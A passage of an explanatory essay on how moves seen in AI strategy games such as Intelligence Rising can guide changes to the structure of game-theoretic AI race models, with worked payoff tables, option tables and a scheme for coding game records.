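# Turning moves seen in AI strategy games into structure for AI race models

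## Two-player race models and AI strategy games

An AI race is a competition between firms or states to be first to build advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers study these races with race models, which are games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a race model, two or more developers compete to finish first, and each trades speed against safety. Most of this work stems from a worry that developers who fear losing will take fewer precautions, because precautions take time, and that if the resulting system causes a disaster, it will harm people who never entered the race.

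Other researchers study the same competition through AI strategy games, or tabletop exercises. Participants play governments, AI labs or other parties in an imagined future, and a facilitator, who runs the session, decides the results of their moves. Players choose how fast to go, as the developers in a race model do, but they also form blocs, pay one another, take over companies, hide projects, break deals and attack whoever is ahead. The simplest race models include none of these other moves.

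Records of these games could help a modeller decide which parts of a model's structure to change. Structure here means the model's actors, actions, order of play, information and payoff terms (the components of what each actor gains or loses), but not their numerical values. No published study appears to have used records of a game to revise a race model. The closest is *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which reports what three facilitators of the game Intelligence Rising learned from 43 sessions but does not turn those lessons into a formal model.

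### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and deliberately simple race model. It was a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University and became a journal article in 2016. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability c, its skill at building AI, is drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

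A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as someone builds it safely. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The ceiling µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins, but if µ is small, a slightly more reckless team can overtake almost any other team.

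To predict what the teams will do, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium (equilibrium from here on), a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. They suggest that real teams might reach one by trimming their precautions little by little in response to each other's cuts, until no team gains by cutting further.

Their simplest case, in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, takes only a few lines. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than watching a rival win, since the winner collects 1 with probability s and the onlooker collects 1 − e with the same probability. So the cut brings a gain of ε × s × e/µ. It also has a cost. In the one case out of n in which the team would have won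 anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Gain and loss balance when

s = µ/(e × n),

provided that µ is smaller than e × n. If µ is larger, every team chooses total safety. The probability of disaster is whatever is left, 1 − µ/(e × n).

For two teams with full enmity and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, s falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 0.8. If two teams have enmity of 0.5 and µ is still 1, they take full precautions and the danger disappears. As µ approaches 0, precautions vanish. The paper also solves the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's.

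Based on these results, Armstrong and colleagues recommend steering research toward approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage, building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, encouraging teams to merge, and seeking agreements that move everyone off the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous. A team in their model can do none of these things, because it chooses only a value of s. Enmity and the number of teams are fixed before play begins, so the modeller has to set a smaller n to represent a merger. In a footnote, they list possible refinements, including uncertain information about capability, different enmities between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time.

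Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, took up the last of these. In each round of their race, a developer plays either SAFE, which has a cost, or UNSAFE, which is free and faster. Developers share a modest market benefit each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a far larger prize, which is split if there is a tie. An UNSAFE developer may be found out and lose that round's benefit. It may also suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings, and the chance of this grows with the share of rounds in which it played UNSAFE. Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with SAFE and then copy their rival's previous move. Han and colleagues compute which strategies spread in a population whose members tend to imitate whoever earns more, rather than solving for an equilibrium among calculating players. In a short race,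 the final prize is much larger than everything earned along the way. If UNSAFE developers are then k times as fast as SAFE ones, a pair of safe developers earns more than a pair of unsafe ones whenever the setback probability exceeds 1 − 1/k, but imitation favours safety only when it exceeds 1 − 1/(3k). For k = 1.5, these thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would all be better off safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe. In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the final prize, and the safe and copying strategies generally prevail unless the risks of a setback and of being found out are both low.

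### The baseline race

The baseline race, a smaller example with invented numbers, shows the same trap. It is easier to alter, and readers can check its numbers by hand.

Two labs, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. Each chooses Safe or Fast once, without seeing the other's choice. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If one is Fast and the other Safe, the Fast lab wins with probability 0.8. A Safe winner never causes a disaster, but a Fast winner causes one with probability 0.25. The loser gets 0, and a disaster leaves both labs with 0.

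The payoffs follow by multiplication:

- If both labs choose Safe, each wins half the time and keeps the whole prize: 0.5 × 100 = 50.
- If one chooses Fast and the other Safe, the Fast lab wins with probability 0.8 and avoids disaster with probability 0.75, which gives 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60. The Safe lab wins the remaining fifth of the time and gets 0.2 × 100 = 20.
- If both choose Fast, each wins half the time and avoids disaster in three cases out of four: 0.5 × 0.75 × 100 = 37.5.

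In each cell of the table below, lab A's payoff comes first.

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 50, 50 | 20, 60 |
| **A chooses Fast** | 60, 20 | 37.5, 37.5 |

If lab B is Safe, lab A gets 60 from Fast and 50 from Safe. If B is Fast, A gets 37.5 from Fast and 20 from Safe. Fast is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to go Fast. Each lab then gets 37.5 instead of the 50 it would get if both were Safe, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to one in four. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the labs that they would both be better off if both were Safe changes nothing, because a lab that expected its rival to be Safe would still gain 10 by going Fast.

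Whether the trap exists depends on the probability of disaster, which we can call d instead of fixing it at 0.25. Going Fast against a Safe rival yields 80 × (1 − d), which beats 50 as long as d is below 0.375. Going Fast against a Fast rival yields 50 × (1 − d), which beats 20 as long as d is below 0.6. So when d is between 0 and 0.375, both labs go Fast and both do worse than if they had both gone Safe. Between 0.375 and 0.6, there are two equilibria, one where both labs go Safe and one where both go Fast, and each lab wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Above 0.6, neither lab goes Fast, whatever the other does.

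The baseline race is a coarse version of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Safe corresponds to s = 1 and Fast to s = 0.75. Enmity is 1, since a lab gets nothing whether its rival succeeds or causes a disaster. For a team with s = 0.75 to beat a fully safe team 80% of the time, the capability ceiling µ must be about 0.68. But by the formula above, two teams with that ceiling and a free choice of s would settle at 0.68/2, or 0.34, with a disaster probability of about 66%. The baseline race limits that probability to 25% only because Fast is its riskiest option, so the result depends in good part on which options the modeller includes.

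### How Intelligence Rising works

Nobody writes such a list in advance for a free-form strategy game. Intelligence Rising grew out of a 2017 role-play at the Future of Humanity Institute with three participants, including Shahar Avin, a researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, the session "did not end well". For the next two years, Avin and his collaborators ran the exercise with almost no rules. Players chose their own roles, from heads of state to advocacy groups, and could take any action they thought of in the time available. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 such events, with between 3 and 70 participants.

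Complete freedom made the sessions hard to compare, so the designers began to add rules. An intermediate version had eight roles: a president and a defence chief for both the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI research for both Alphabet and Tencent. After a design workshop in 2019, the roles became four teams, two playing states and two playing multinational technology firms. Each team has a budget and three abstract kinds of power (soft, hard and cyber), and the facilitator tracks all four as numbers.

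A session usually takes about four hours with four to twelve players. Each turn stands for two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years, which means five to seven turns. Within a turn, play runs roughly as follows:

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have decided for that turn. It writes two "policy actions" in its own words and divides its research effort among possible projects. It may keep either part secret.
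3. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, handles the secret ones privately, and describes the new state of the world.

A government can take only two policy actions per turn, so its attention is scarce. If it uses one on export controls and the other on a treaty, it cannot launch a cyberattack that turn.

Research follows stricter rules. A technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which earlier ones, shows the teams what they can pursue. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, each organisation has a limited stock of AI "talent", assigns it to research or products, in public or in private, and rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. More talent improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it. The designers later simplified the tree to two lanes, one for language and world-modelling and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments.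 Both lanes lead through numbered levels toward radically transformative AI, the designers' term for systems that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. The 2020 online version also gave each team formal victory conditions and added conditions under which everybody loses.

Policy actions have no such mechanism. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the facilitator still has to use a good deal of judgement on the spot, considering the teams' powers and budgets. In the early free-form games, the facilitator sometimes drew a random number to help decide.

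Much of this resembles a race model. The research allocation is like a choice of speed, the top of the tree is a finish line, and the dice correspond to the 0.8 in the baseline race. The two policy actions have no counterpart in the payoff table.

### What players can do that a payoff table cannot hold

A payoff table requires a complete list of options before the analysis starts. Avin and colleagues justify role-play partly by arguing that no such list is available for AI. They take from the policy scholar E. A. Parson three conditions that make role-play suitable: key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents, the available choices are ambiguous or poorly known, and many complex organisations may have to work together. Game theory was designed for the first condition, but a payoff table fails under the second because a modeller cannot calculate the payoff of an option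 nobody has thought of.

In the early games, players taxed technology companies or broke them up, lobbied governments, tempted researchers to change country or employer, bought firms for their intellectual property, spied, interfered with rivals' digital systems, and negotiated to share data, funding and hardware. The facilitators told participants to be realistic but not overcautious, and suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely. After the designers added formal research rules, some players got around them by proposing new products or founding new organisations mid-game.

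Free-form play also leaves open who counts as an actor, whereas the baseline race always has two labs. In their games, Avin and colleagues saw lasting coalitions between a government and a company in the same country, between governments, and between companies. They also saw alliances between roles inside different organisations, such as the heads of two AI labs. These alliances are awkward to represent in any model that treats a lab as a single decision-maker with a single payoff.

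Strategy games also allow more flexible timing. The labs in the baseline race decide once and cannot react, whereas players in a strategy game face the results of earlier turns and can respond to them. Avin and colleagues found that players agreed on safety more easily when cooperation began early in the game, or when they recognised a common threat such as a major accident. Players could then excuse earlier espionage or poaching. A two-by-two table cannot represent an accident that changes players' decisions without ending the race.

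A payoff table gives every outcome a number, but players in a strategy game must work out for themselves what winning is worth. Someone playing the president of the United States, for example, gets background information and an instruction to pursue that role's aims. Players still raced. Avin and colleagues report that in almost all the games, players kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when the benefit was unclear and earlier advances had already proved destabilising. This could count as support for race models, since people with no payoff table behaved much like labs A and B. It could also be an effect of the design, because a technology tree encourages players to keep advancing, and the designers say they made talent scarce to create tension between players. The results of the early games fit both explanations.

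Research by K. C. Green and co-authors, cited by Avin and colleagues, gives some independent reason to take what players do seriously. It concerns forecasting the decisions that parties to a conflict will make. Experts and novices alike forecast badly when asked only to imagine themselves in another party's position. When people took the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the real ones much more often. But those conflicts had real outcomes to check against, and the contest over radically transformative AI has none so far. The games also compress events. Avin and colleagues warn players in every debrief that the scenario assumes fairly rapid technological progress, which they chose partly because it makes the game more dramatic.

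Letting players try anything makes a game's results harder for an outsider to check. A facilitator has to decide what each move leads to, so the facilitator's picture of the world replaces the payoff table. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising differed in how they resolved a state's takeover of a company and in how safe they judged an advanced AI system to be. The safety judgement plays the same part as the 0.25 in the baseline race. A reader who thinks 0.25 is too low can change it to 0.4, redo the multiplication, and find that both players choosing Safe is now an equilibrium. But if the reader disagrees with a facilitator's ruling in the third turn of a game, there is no way to replay the remaining turns, because every team's moves in them responded to that ruling.

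## What it means for a model to leave out a move

A model leaves out a move when players make that move in the game but no action or combination of actions in the model can represent it. In the baseline race, for example, lab A cannot pay lab B to go Safe, because each lab chooses only its own speed and no pair of speeds transfers money from one lab to the other. A game record usually describes many more moves than a race model has actions, but the model can still represent most of the extra moves.

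A modeller who adds structure for every unfamiliar move in a game record will end up with a large model that gives much the same answers as the small one. Before adding structure, it is worth checking whether the model already contains the move under another name, whether the move changes only one of the model's numbers, and whether the model's players could make the move but never do.

### Moves that only look omitted

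Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies close to radically transformative AI often put most of their research into capabilities and ignored safety until the end. The baseline race represents this behaviour as a single action, Fast. A modeller can check such a translation by replacing the players' description with the model's action and seeing whether this leaves out anything that affected later play. Here it might, because some of these companies also pressed governments to pay for the safety work, and Fast does not cover lobbying.

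Other moves change only the model's numbers. Technology firms in Intelligence Rising often recruited AI researchers or poached them from competitors. Suppose lab A poaches researchers from lab B and now wins 60% of races at equal speed, 85% of those in which it alone is Fast, and 30% of those in which it alone is Safe. Each lab still gets a higher payoff from Fast than from Safe whatever the other does, so both go Fast, and A gets 45 and B gets 30. A bigger lead could change the incentives. If A won 70% of races at equal speed and 90% of those in which it alone was Fast, it would get 70 from Safe against a Safe rival and only 67.5 from Fast. A modeller can find this out by changing the numbers in the payoff table, without adding anything to it.

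Changing a model's numbers is enough to study how the race goes after poaching. Studying whether labs will poach and how their rivals will respond requires making poaching an action, because a lab chooses to poach and gives something up to do it. In Intelligence Rising, for example, poaching uses one of a team's two policy actions.

Moves that players could have made but didn't are harder to find, since they leave nothing in the record to code. In almost all of the 43 games, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice of delaying because of safety concerns. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team ever took it. Ignorance probably wasn't the reason, because at least 39 of the games included some players with expert knowledge of the field, and teams playing companies had spent much time telling governments how important safety was. The facilitators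 know that delay was possible only because they offered it, and a coder who looked only at the moves played could easily conclude that the option didn't exist.

The baseline race also leaves out the option to delay deployment. Its labs choose between Safe and Fast before anyone has won, but a team can delay deployment only once its system is ready. Adding this option takes one more step, in which a lab that has won by going Fast chooses whether to deploy or wait. Deploying at once has an expected value of 0.75 × 100 = 75. Waiting until the system is safe has an expected value of 100 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that its rival overtakes it. Waiting is better only if q is below 0.25. In Intelligence Rising, more than one team often reached the top of the technology tree on the final turn, so q was probably high, and a lab maximizing expected value would also have refused to wait.

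The refusals may also be an artefact of the game. A team that waits on the final turn has no later turn to benefit in, and the game's victory conditions may have encouraged teams to deploy. Games in which one team had a long lead and several turns left would help to separate these explanations, because q would be low and the team would lose little by waiting. If teams still refused to wait, the baseline race with a delay added would describe their decisions poorly.

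### Where a missing move can go

If a move really is missing, the modeller has to decide which part of the structure to change. The table below lists each possible repair, a question for checking whether it is needed, and a move from Intelligence Rising that requires it.

| Repair | Test question | Move in Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| New actor | Does someone with separate aims make a choice that affects the outcome? | A newly elected US president abandons the previous one's agreements |
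| New action | Can an existing actor do something that no mix of its listed actions would bring about? | China blockades Taiwan's semiconductor exports |
| New payoff term | Do the same choices now leave someone better or worse off? | The US government rewards a firm for developing autonomous weapons |
| New information rule | Would someone choose differently if they knew what another actor had done? | Tencent, a Chinese technology firm, runs a secret project to build the most advanced AI |
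| New order of play | Does the outcome change if someone moves earlier, later or a second time? | A team that is about to lose attacks before its rival deploys |
| Means of enforcing promises | Can one side break its word after getting what it wanted, and what happens if it does? | Microsoft signs a treaty limiting its research and breaks it in secret |

A single move can require several changes to the model. Microsoft's secret breach of the treaty raises both the question about promises and the question about information, since the other signatories might have left had they known.

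"The government backs a lab" is a harder case because the phrase covers many moves. In most games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw states race by working through companies. The states funded companies, bought their services or formed public-private partnerships with them. Unconditional funding, like poaching, changes only the lab's chance of winning.

Suppose instead that each government promises to keep its own lab in business if the lab loses, and that this is worth 40 to the lab unless there is a disaster. This adds a payoff term for the loser. If both labs go Safe, each now gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, and a lab that switches to Fast gets 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 68. If both go Fast, each gets 52.5, and a lab that switches to Safe gets 20 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 40 = 44. Both labs going Safe is now an equilibrium, so each has a reason to go Safe if it trusts the other to do the same. Both going Fast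 is still an equilibrium too.

A government that wants something in return has to be an actor in the model, since it can refuse, bargain or withdraw. In quite a few games, US technology companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or favourable policy. US companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did, so a model of a US deal probably needs an information rule and some account of what happens when a company breaks its word. In US partnerships, the companies often kept the final decision on deployment while the government kept its military power to protect them. A model that treats the company and government as a single player would leave out that division.

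On the Chinese teams, the players for the government and the technology company often spent most of their turns at the same table, planning their moves together, though nobody had told them to. A model that gave each of them a separate payoff and choice would include a bargain that the players never had to strike. So a note that a government backed a lab is too vague for a modeller, who also needs to know who could have refused, what each side gave up, and who found out.

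### Option tables

An option table is a useful halfway form between a page of notes and a solved game. It lists the actors and the options each can take or leave, and a column of yes and no answers describes one possible outcome. The mathematician Nigel Howard used it in metagame analysis, a method for studying conflicts that he set out in 1971. Later methods kept the format. Ben-Haim and Hipel (2002), who studied the Cuban Missile Crisis this way, describe the graph model for conflict resolution as an expansion and reformulation of conflict analysis, which itself extended Howard's method. Hipel et al. explain the graph model using a climate negotiation between the United States and China.

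Suppose a facilitator's notes contain this invented entry: "The government offers lab A computing power if it goes Safe. Lab B carries on as before." Three actors with one option each make eight columns.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government: back lab A | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lab A: go Fast | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
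| Lab B: go Fast | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

For the next step, a modeller only has to say which of two columns an actor prefers, not how much the actor values each one. We assume that each lab prefers Fast to Safe whatever the others do, as in the baseline race, and that the government prefers to back lab A when lab B plays Fast and to save its computing power when lab B plays Safe.

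An equilibrium is a column that no actor wants to leave by changing its own answer. If nothing prevents lab A from taking the computing power and going Fast anyway, the only equilibrium is column 8, in which the government backs lab A and both labs go Fast, so the offer does not improve safety.

If the government can cut off the computing power as soon as lab A goes Fast, columns 6 and 8 can no longer happen, so the modeller strikes them out. Column 4, with no backing and both labs Fast, then becomes an equilibrium. Column 7, in which a backed lab A goes Safe against a Fast rival, also becomes one if lab A prefers it to column 4, and a facilitator can ask the player whether it does. In the baseline race, lab A gets 37.5 in column 4, so it would prefer column 7 only if the computing power raised a Safe lab's chance of beating a Fast one from 0.2 to more than 0.375.

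Even then, lab A and the government may never get from column 4 to column 7. Lab A would have to go Safe first and trust the government to follow, or the two would have to move together. *Matrix Representations and Extension of the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* describes two standard checks for these issues, done after the main analysis. Status quo analysis determines whether the actors can reach an equilibrium from where they start, and coalition analysis deals with groups of actors.

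Howard's approach also lets the analyst consider replies. In column 1, both labs are Safe and neither has backing. Lab A would gain by going Fast, but lab B could then go Fast too, leaving lab A in column 4 and worse off than before. If both labs foresee this, column 1 can be stable, although it is not an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. The argument works only if labs can see and answer each other's moves, which the baseline race does not allow.

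Each new option doubles the number of columns in an option table, so ten options make 1,024 columns before the modeller removes any. Like a payoff table, an option table covers only the options somebody thought to write down.

### Moves that nobody has thought of

Ordinary game theory assumes that every player knows every move that anyone can make. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, drop this assumption. In their opening example, player A can stop the game at once, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to player B, who has two options. The first gives A 0 and B 2, and the second gives both players more than stopping would. If A knows about both options, there is an equilibrium in which A passes and B chooses the second. If A doesn't know that the second option exists, A expects to get 0 by passing, and so stops.

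A single game tree cannot describe this situation, because the players have different trees in mind. Halpern and Rêgo instead use a collection of games, made up of the game as the modeller sees it and the games that some player might believe is the true one. In their version of equilibrium, each player has a separate strategy for each game they might think they are in, and each strategy must be a best reply within its game.

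Awareness can also change as people play. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, gives an example with an employer who can do a job herself or delegate it to a worker. She knows of two things the worker could do, and she is better off delegating whichever he does. The worker also has a third option she doesn't know about, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes that option, and she learns of it. If they play again, she does the work herself.

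Schipper argues that the first round cannot be an equilibrium in the usual sense, even though both players did the best they could with what they knew. Economists often interpret an equilibrium as the behavior people settle into after long experience of one another, but here a single round is enough to change how the players behave. For this reason, Schipper's earlier work with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier avoided equilibrium and studied what players could reasonably do given the moves they can conceive of, without assuming that they already know how the others will play. Schipper also distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds possibilities the player hadn't considered.

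An analyst building a race model is in the employer's position. Improving the estimate of the 0.25 chance of disaster in the baseline race would be learning. Seeing a player bribe a rival's staff for research secrets, if the model has no such action, would be discovery, and it could change the equilibrium just as the third option did. The analyst can't use the theory to find the missing action, though. Schipper can write down the employer's mistake because he knows the worker's full list of options, but nobody has the full list for an AI race. *Self-confirming Games* (2017), an earlier version of Schipper's paper, notes that the sequence of games the players pass through is the modeller's summary and that the players aren't aware of it.

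Thomas Schelling, an economist who applied game theory to nuclear strategy, made the same point in a 1987 essay on war games, which the blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes. He wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". Schelling was explaining why strategists should play through scenarios as well as analyse them. Another player, with different aims, may try something the analyst would not have thought of.

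Playing more games doesn't guarantee a complete list either. Schipper proves that in any finite game, reasonable play can reach a point where further play reveals nothing new. But the players may still have different views of the game then, and one may not know about a move because nobody has had a reason to use it. If a series of strategy games produces no new moves, the model may be complete, or the players may just have settled into habits.

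Halpern and Rêgo offer a partial remedy for players who suspect that they are missing a move. They can include a "virtual" move, which stands for the unknown option, and guess what it would lead to, much as a chess program evaluates a position without playing the game out. A side that suspects its enemy of having an unknown weapon might make peace overtures without knowing what the weapon is. In the baseline race, an unknown option would break the equilibrium if it gave a lab a payoff above 37.5 against a Fast rival. A modeller can't say what the option is, but can ask players whether they know of anything that good.

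### What modellers say they have left out

Papers on race models often list the models' simplifications, and these lists are a natural place to look for omitted moves. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and calculates how valuable it must be before they deploy it. Tan names three limitations: the model has only two players, they do not choose how much to invest in safety research, and a catastrophe costs both the same. Tan expects the main result to hold with more players, because each would still share the cost of a catastrophe whoever caused it.

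Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have two states choose once between pausing and racing towards superintelligence. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15. They find that pausing can serve a state's own interests if it considers a loss of control costly enough. Their list of possible extensions is longer:

- a race that unfolds over time
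- more than two states
- a third choice, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety
- uncertainty about who is ahead
- different beliefs about the cost of losing control
- politics within each state
- a race that goes on after somebody has won

Several of these match what happened in Intelligence Rising. The US government team faced an election every two turns, and a change of party often disrupted trust and agreements. The race also continued after the first success, in the sense that several teams often completed their systems together. In the early free-form sessions, the facilitators tried adding other teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor govern it directly had few options and tended not to change the outcome much. This is compatible with Roussel and colleagues' finding, which concerns additional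 states that could build superintelligence themselves. A modeller who adds players should probably start with those that can do advanced AI research or have power over those that can.

Other common moves are missing from both lists. The facilitators describe theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets as one of the most common things they saw in all games, but neither Tan nor Roussel and colleagues list it as a limitation. Nor do they list poaching, payments between rivals, state takeovers of companies or attacks on the leader. Roussel and colleagues mention in a footnote that a lack of verification could make a moratorium unfeasible, but they don't include broken agreements among their extensions. Tan does study liability for unsafe deployment, sharing of the prize, and verification, but only as outside changes to the conditions of the race, which the players can't propose or refuse.

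Most of the listed extensions relax an assumption already stated in the model, such as by going from two players to n or from equal costs to unequal ones. Neither model has a symbol for theft, so nothing in the equations would prompt an author to mention it. But authors also tend to list the extensions they think someone could solve, so leaving a move off the list doesn't show that they overlooked it. They may have judged it unimportant or too hard to include.

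### Races with only two choices

Laboratory experiments take the opposite approach to free-form games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player 1 step forward and Unsafe 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and then ended with probability 0.2 after each round, so it took nine rounds on average.

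*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models played the same race, gives the payoffs in full. In each round, a Safe player earns 1.0 against a Safe rival and 0.6 against an Unsafe one, while an Unsafe player earns 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2.0 against an Unsafe one. The player ahead at the end wins 100, or 50 in a tie, but may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser keeps the earnings from each round and faces no setback.

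These rules produce quite different races at different caps. The table gives the average payoff to a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Cap on risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, as in the version of the baseline race where disaster is more likely.

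Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that participants would choose Unsafe less often at a cap of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round, which fits the incentive to match. Participants who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this pattern is weaker, even though the paper's title refers to it. Among pairs in which both participants had just played Safe, the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Both patterns come from exploratory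 analysis, so they need testing on new data.

Pham and colleagues found that the language models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate payoffs. Changing the required answer format could also change the models' later choices, even though the rules stayed the same. Anyone producing game records cheaply by having models play would need to check for both problems.

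A laboratory race with only two choices cannot reveal an omitted move. It does let many pairs play under identical rules, and other researchers can repeat the experiment. But the choice of options may also shape the result. In quite a few games of Intelligence Rising, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A participant who falls behind in the laboratory cannot attack, negotiate or steal, and can catch up only by choosing Unsafe. The experiment shows how people behave when they can only race, and some participants who chose Unsafe might have done something else if they had had more options.

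The experiment did point to another kind of gap. First-round choices predicted later ones, so Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy to the three in the 2019 model by Han and colleagues. It starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. In one setting of their model, it became the most common strategy at the 60% cap. The 2019 model already allowed every choice in this strategy, so it hadn't left out a move. Han and colleagues missed the strategy because they had fixed the list of strategies in advance.

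## Coding the records of strategy games

A list of options fixed in advance can leave out moves, so a modeller looking for omitted ones has to start from what players did. The usual way to do this with text is coding, in which people cut a record into short passages and label each one from a shared list so that they can compare and count moves across games. Social scientists have long coded interviews, and economists now code the chat in laboratory games. The steps below come from these studies, but nobody appears to have published results from applying all of them to an AI strategy game.

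### Choosing a record and cutting it into units

A game can leave several kinds of record, and each has gaps. Written orders show what each team did but seldom why. A facilitator's notes include secret moves, because the facilitator resolves them, but may omit deals that teams made without asking for a ruling. Players' later accounts explain their motives, but the players may have forgotten or tidied up parts of what happened.

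The format of the game affects these gaps. Players of the online version of Intelligence Rising use shared slides and a chat service, so they leave a written record. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues found online games harder to follow, because many video calls and private messages ran in parallel. In person, they could follow the whole story, and players tended to invent more creative moves while arguing with their teammates. So in-person games, which seem most likely to produce an omitted move, may also leave the least writing unless someone records the room.

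The next step is to divide the record into units. For a race model, a useful unit is one actor doing one thing to one target in one turn. A treaty with four signatories counts as four units, and a message in which a team both offers money and threatens sanctions counts as two.

Sometimes a game's records limit whom a coder can identify as the actor. *Advancing Methodology for Social Science Research Using Alternate Reality Games* (Seif El-Nasr, Harteveld and colleagues, 2021) studied teams in a marketing game. The logs held every team decision, but the researchers could not tell which member had contributed what. They had also collected the teams' chat messages but had not yet had time to match them to the decisions. Most race models treat a lab as one decision-maker, so coding moves by team is usually detailed enough. An exception is a team whose members argue with each other, as some teams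 playing technology firms did in Intelligence Rising when the US government asked them for autonomous weapons.

Each unit then becomes an entry with seven fields:

- the actor
- the act, in words close to the player's own
- the target, if there is one
- whether the act was secret or public
- what the actor received or expected in return
- what the facilitator ruled, including dice rolls and hints
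- what followed, meaning the later moves that responded to this one

The last four fields take the most work to fill in, and coders will be tempted to skip them. But a modeller needs them to choose between a new action, a payoff term, an information rule and a means of enforcing promises. An entry that records only "Microsoft signs a treaty" gives no basis for that choice.

### One session, coded

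One group published an account of its online session of Intelligence Rising. It includes a summary by the facilitator and recollections by three of the five players, who represented China, Alphabet and one half of the US team. The Tencent player did not write one. The table codes eight of the main moves, and its last column shows how far the baseline race can represent each one, with Alphabet as lab A and China and Tencent together as lab B.

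| Actor | Act | Target | Secret or public | In return | Facilitator's ruling | What followed | In the baseline race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Builds up cyber power | None | Secret | Nothing | Early dice rolls fail, but benefits accumulate | China gains a large cyber lead | Only as a better chance of winning |
| United States | Signs an agreement to stop most capabilities research | China, Tencent, Alphabet | Public | The same promise from the others | Companies that no player controls carry on | Alphabet worries about those companies | Both labs Safe, but no promise |
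| United States | Agrees to ignore Alphabet's work on cyber weapons | Alphabet | Secret | Help against China's cyber lead | None recorded | Alphabet goes further than agreed | No |
| Alphabet | Researches human-level decision-making | None | Public | Nothing | Too late to make it secret | Other countries blame the US, and China attacks | Fast, but no broken promise |
| China | Attacks Alphabet's headquarters and servers | Alphabet | Public | Nothing | The attack removes most of Alphabet's talent | Alphabet fails to build its system | Only as a worse chance for Alphabet |
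| United States | Offers to submit to China | China | Public | Nothing | Low odds, and the dice roll fails | The US backs Alphabet | No |
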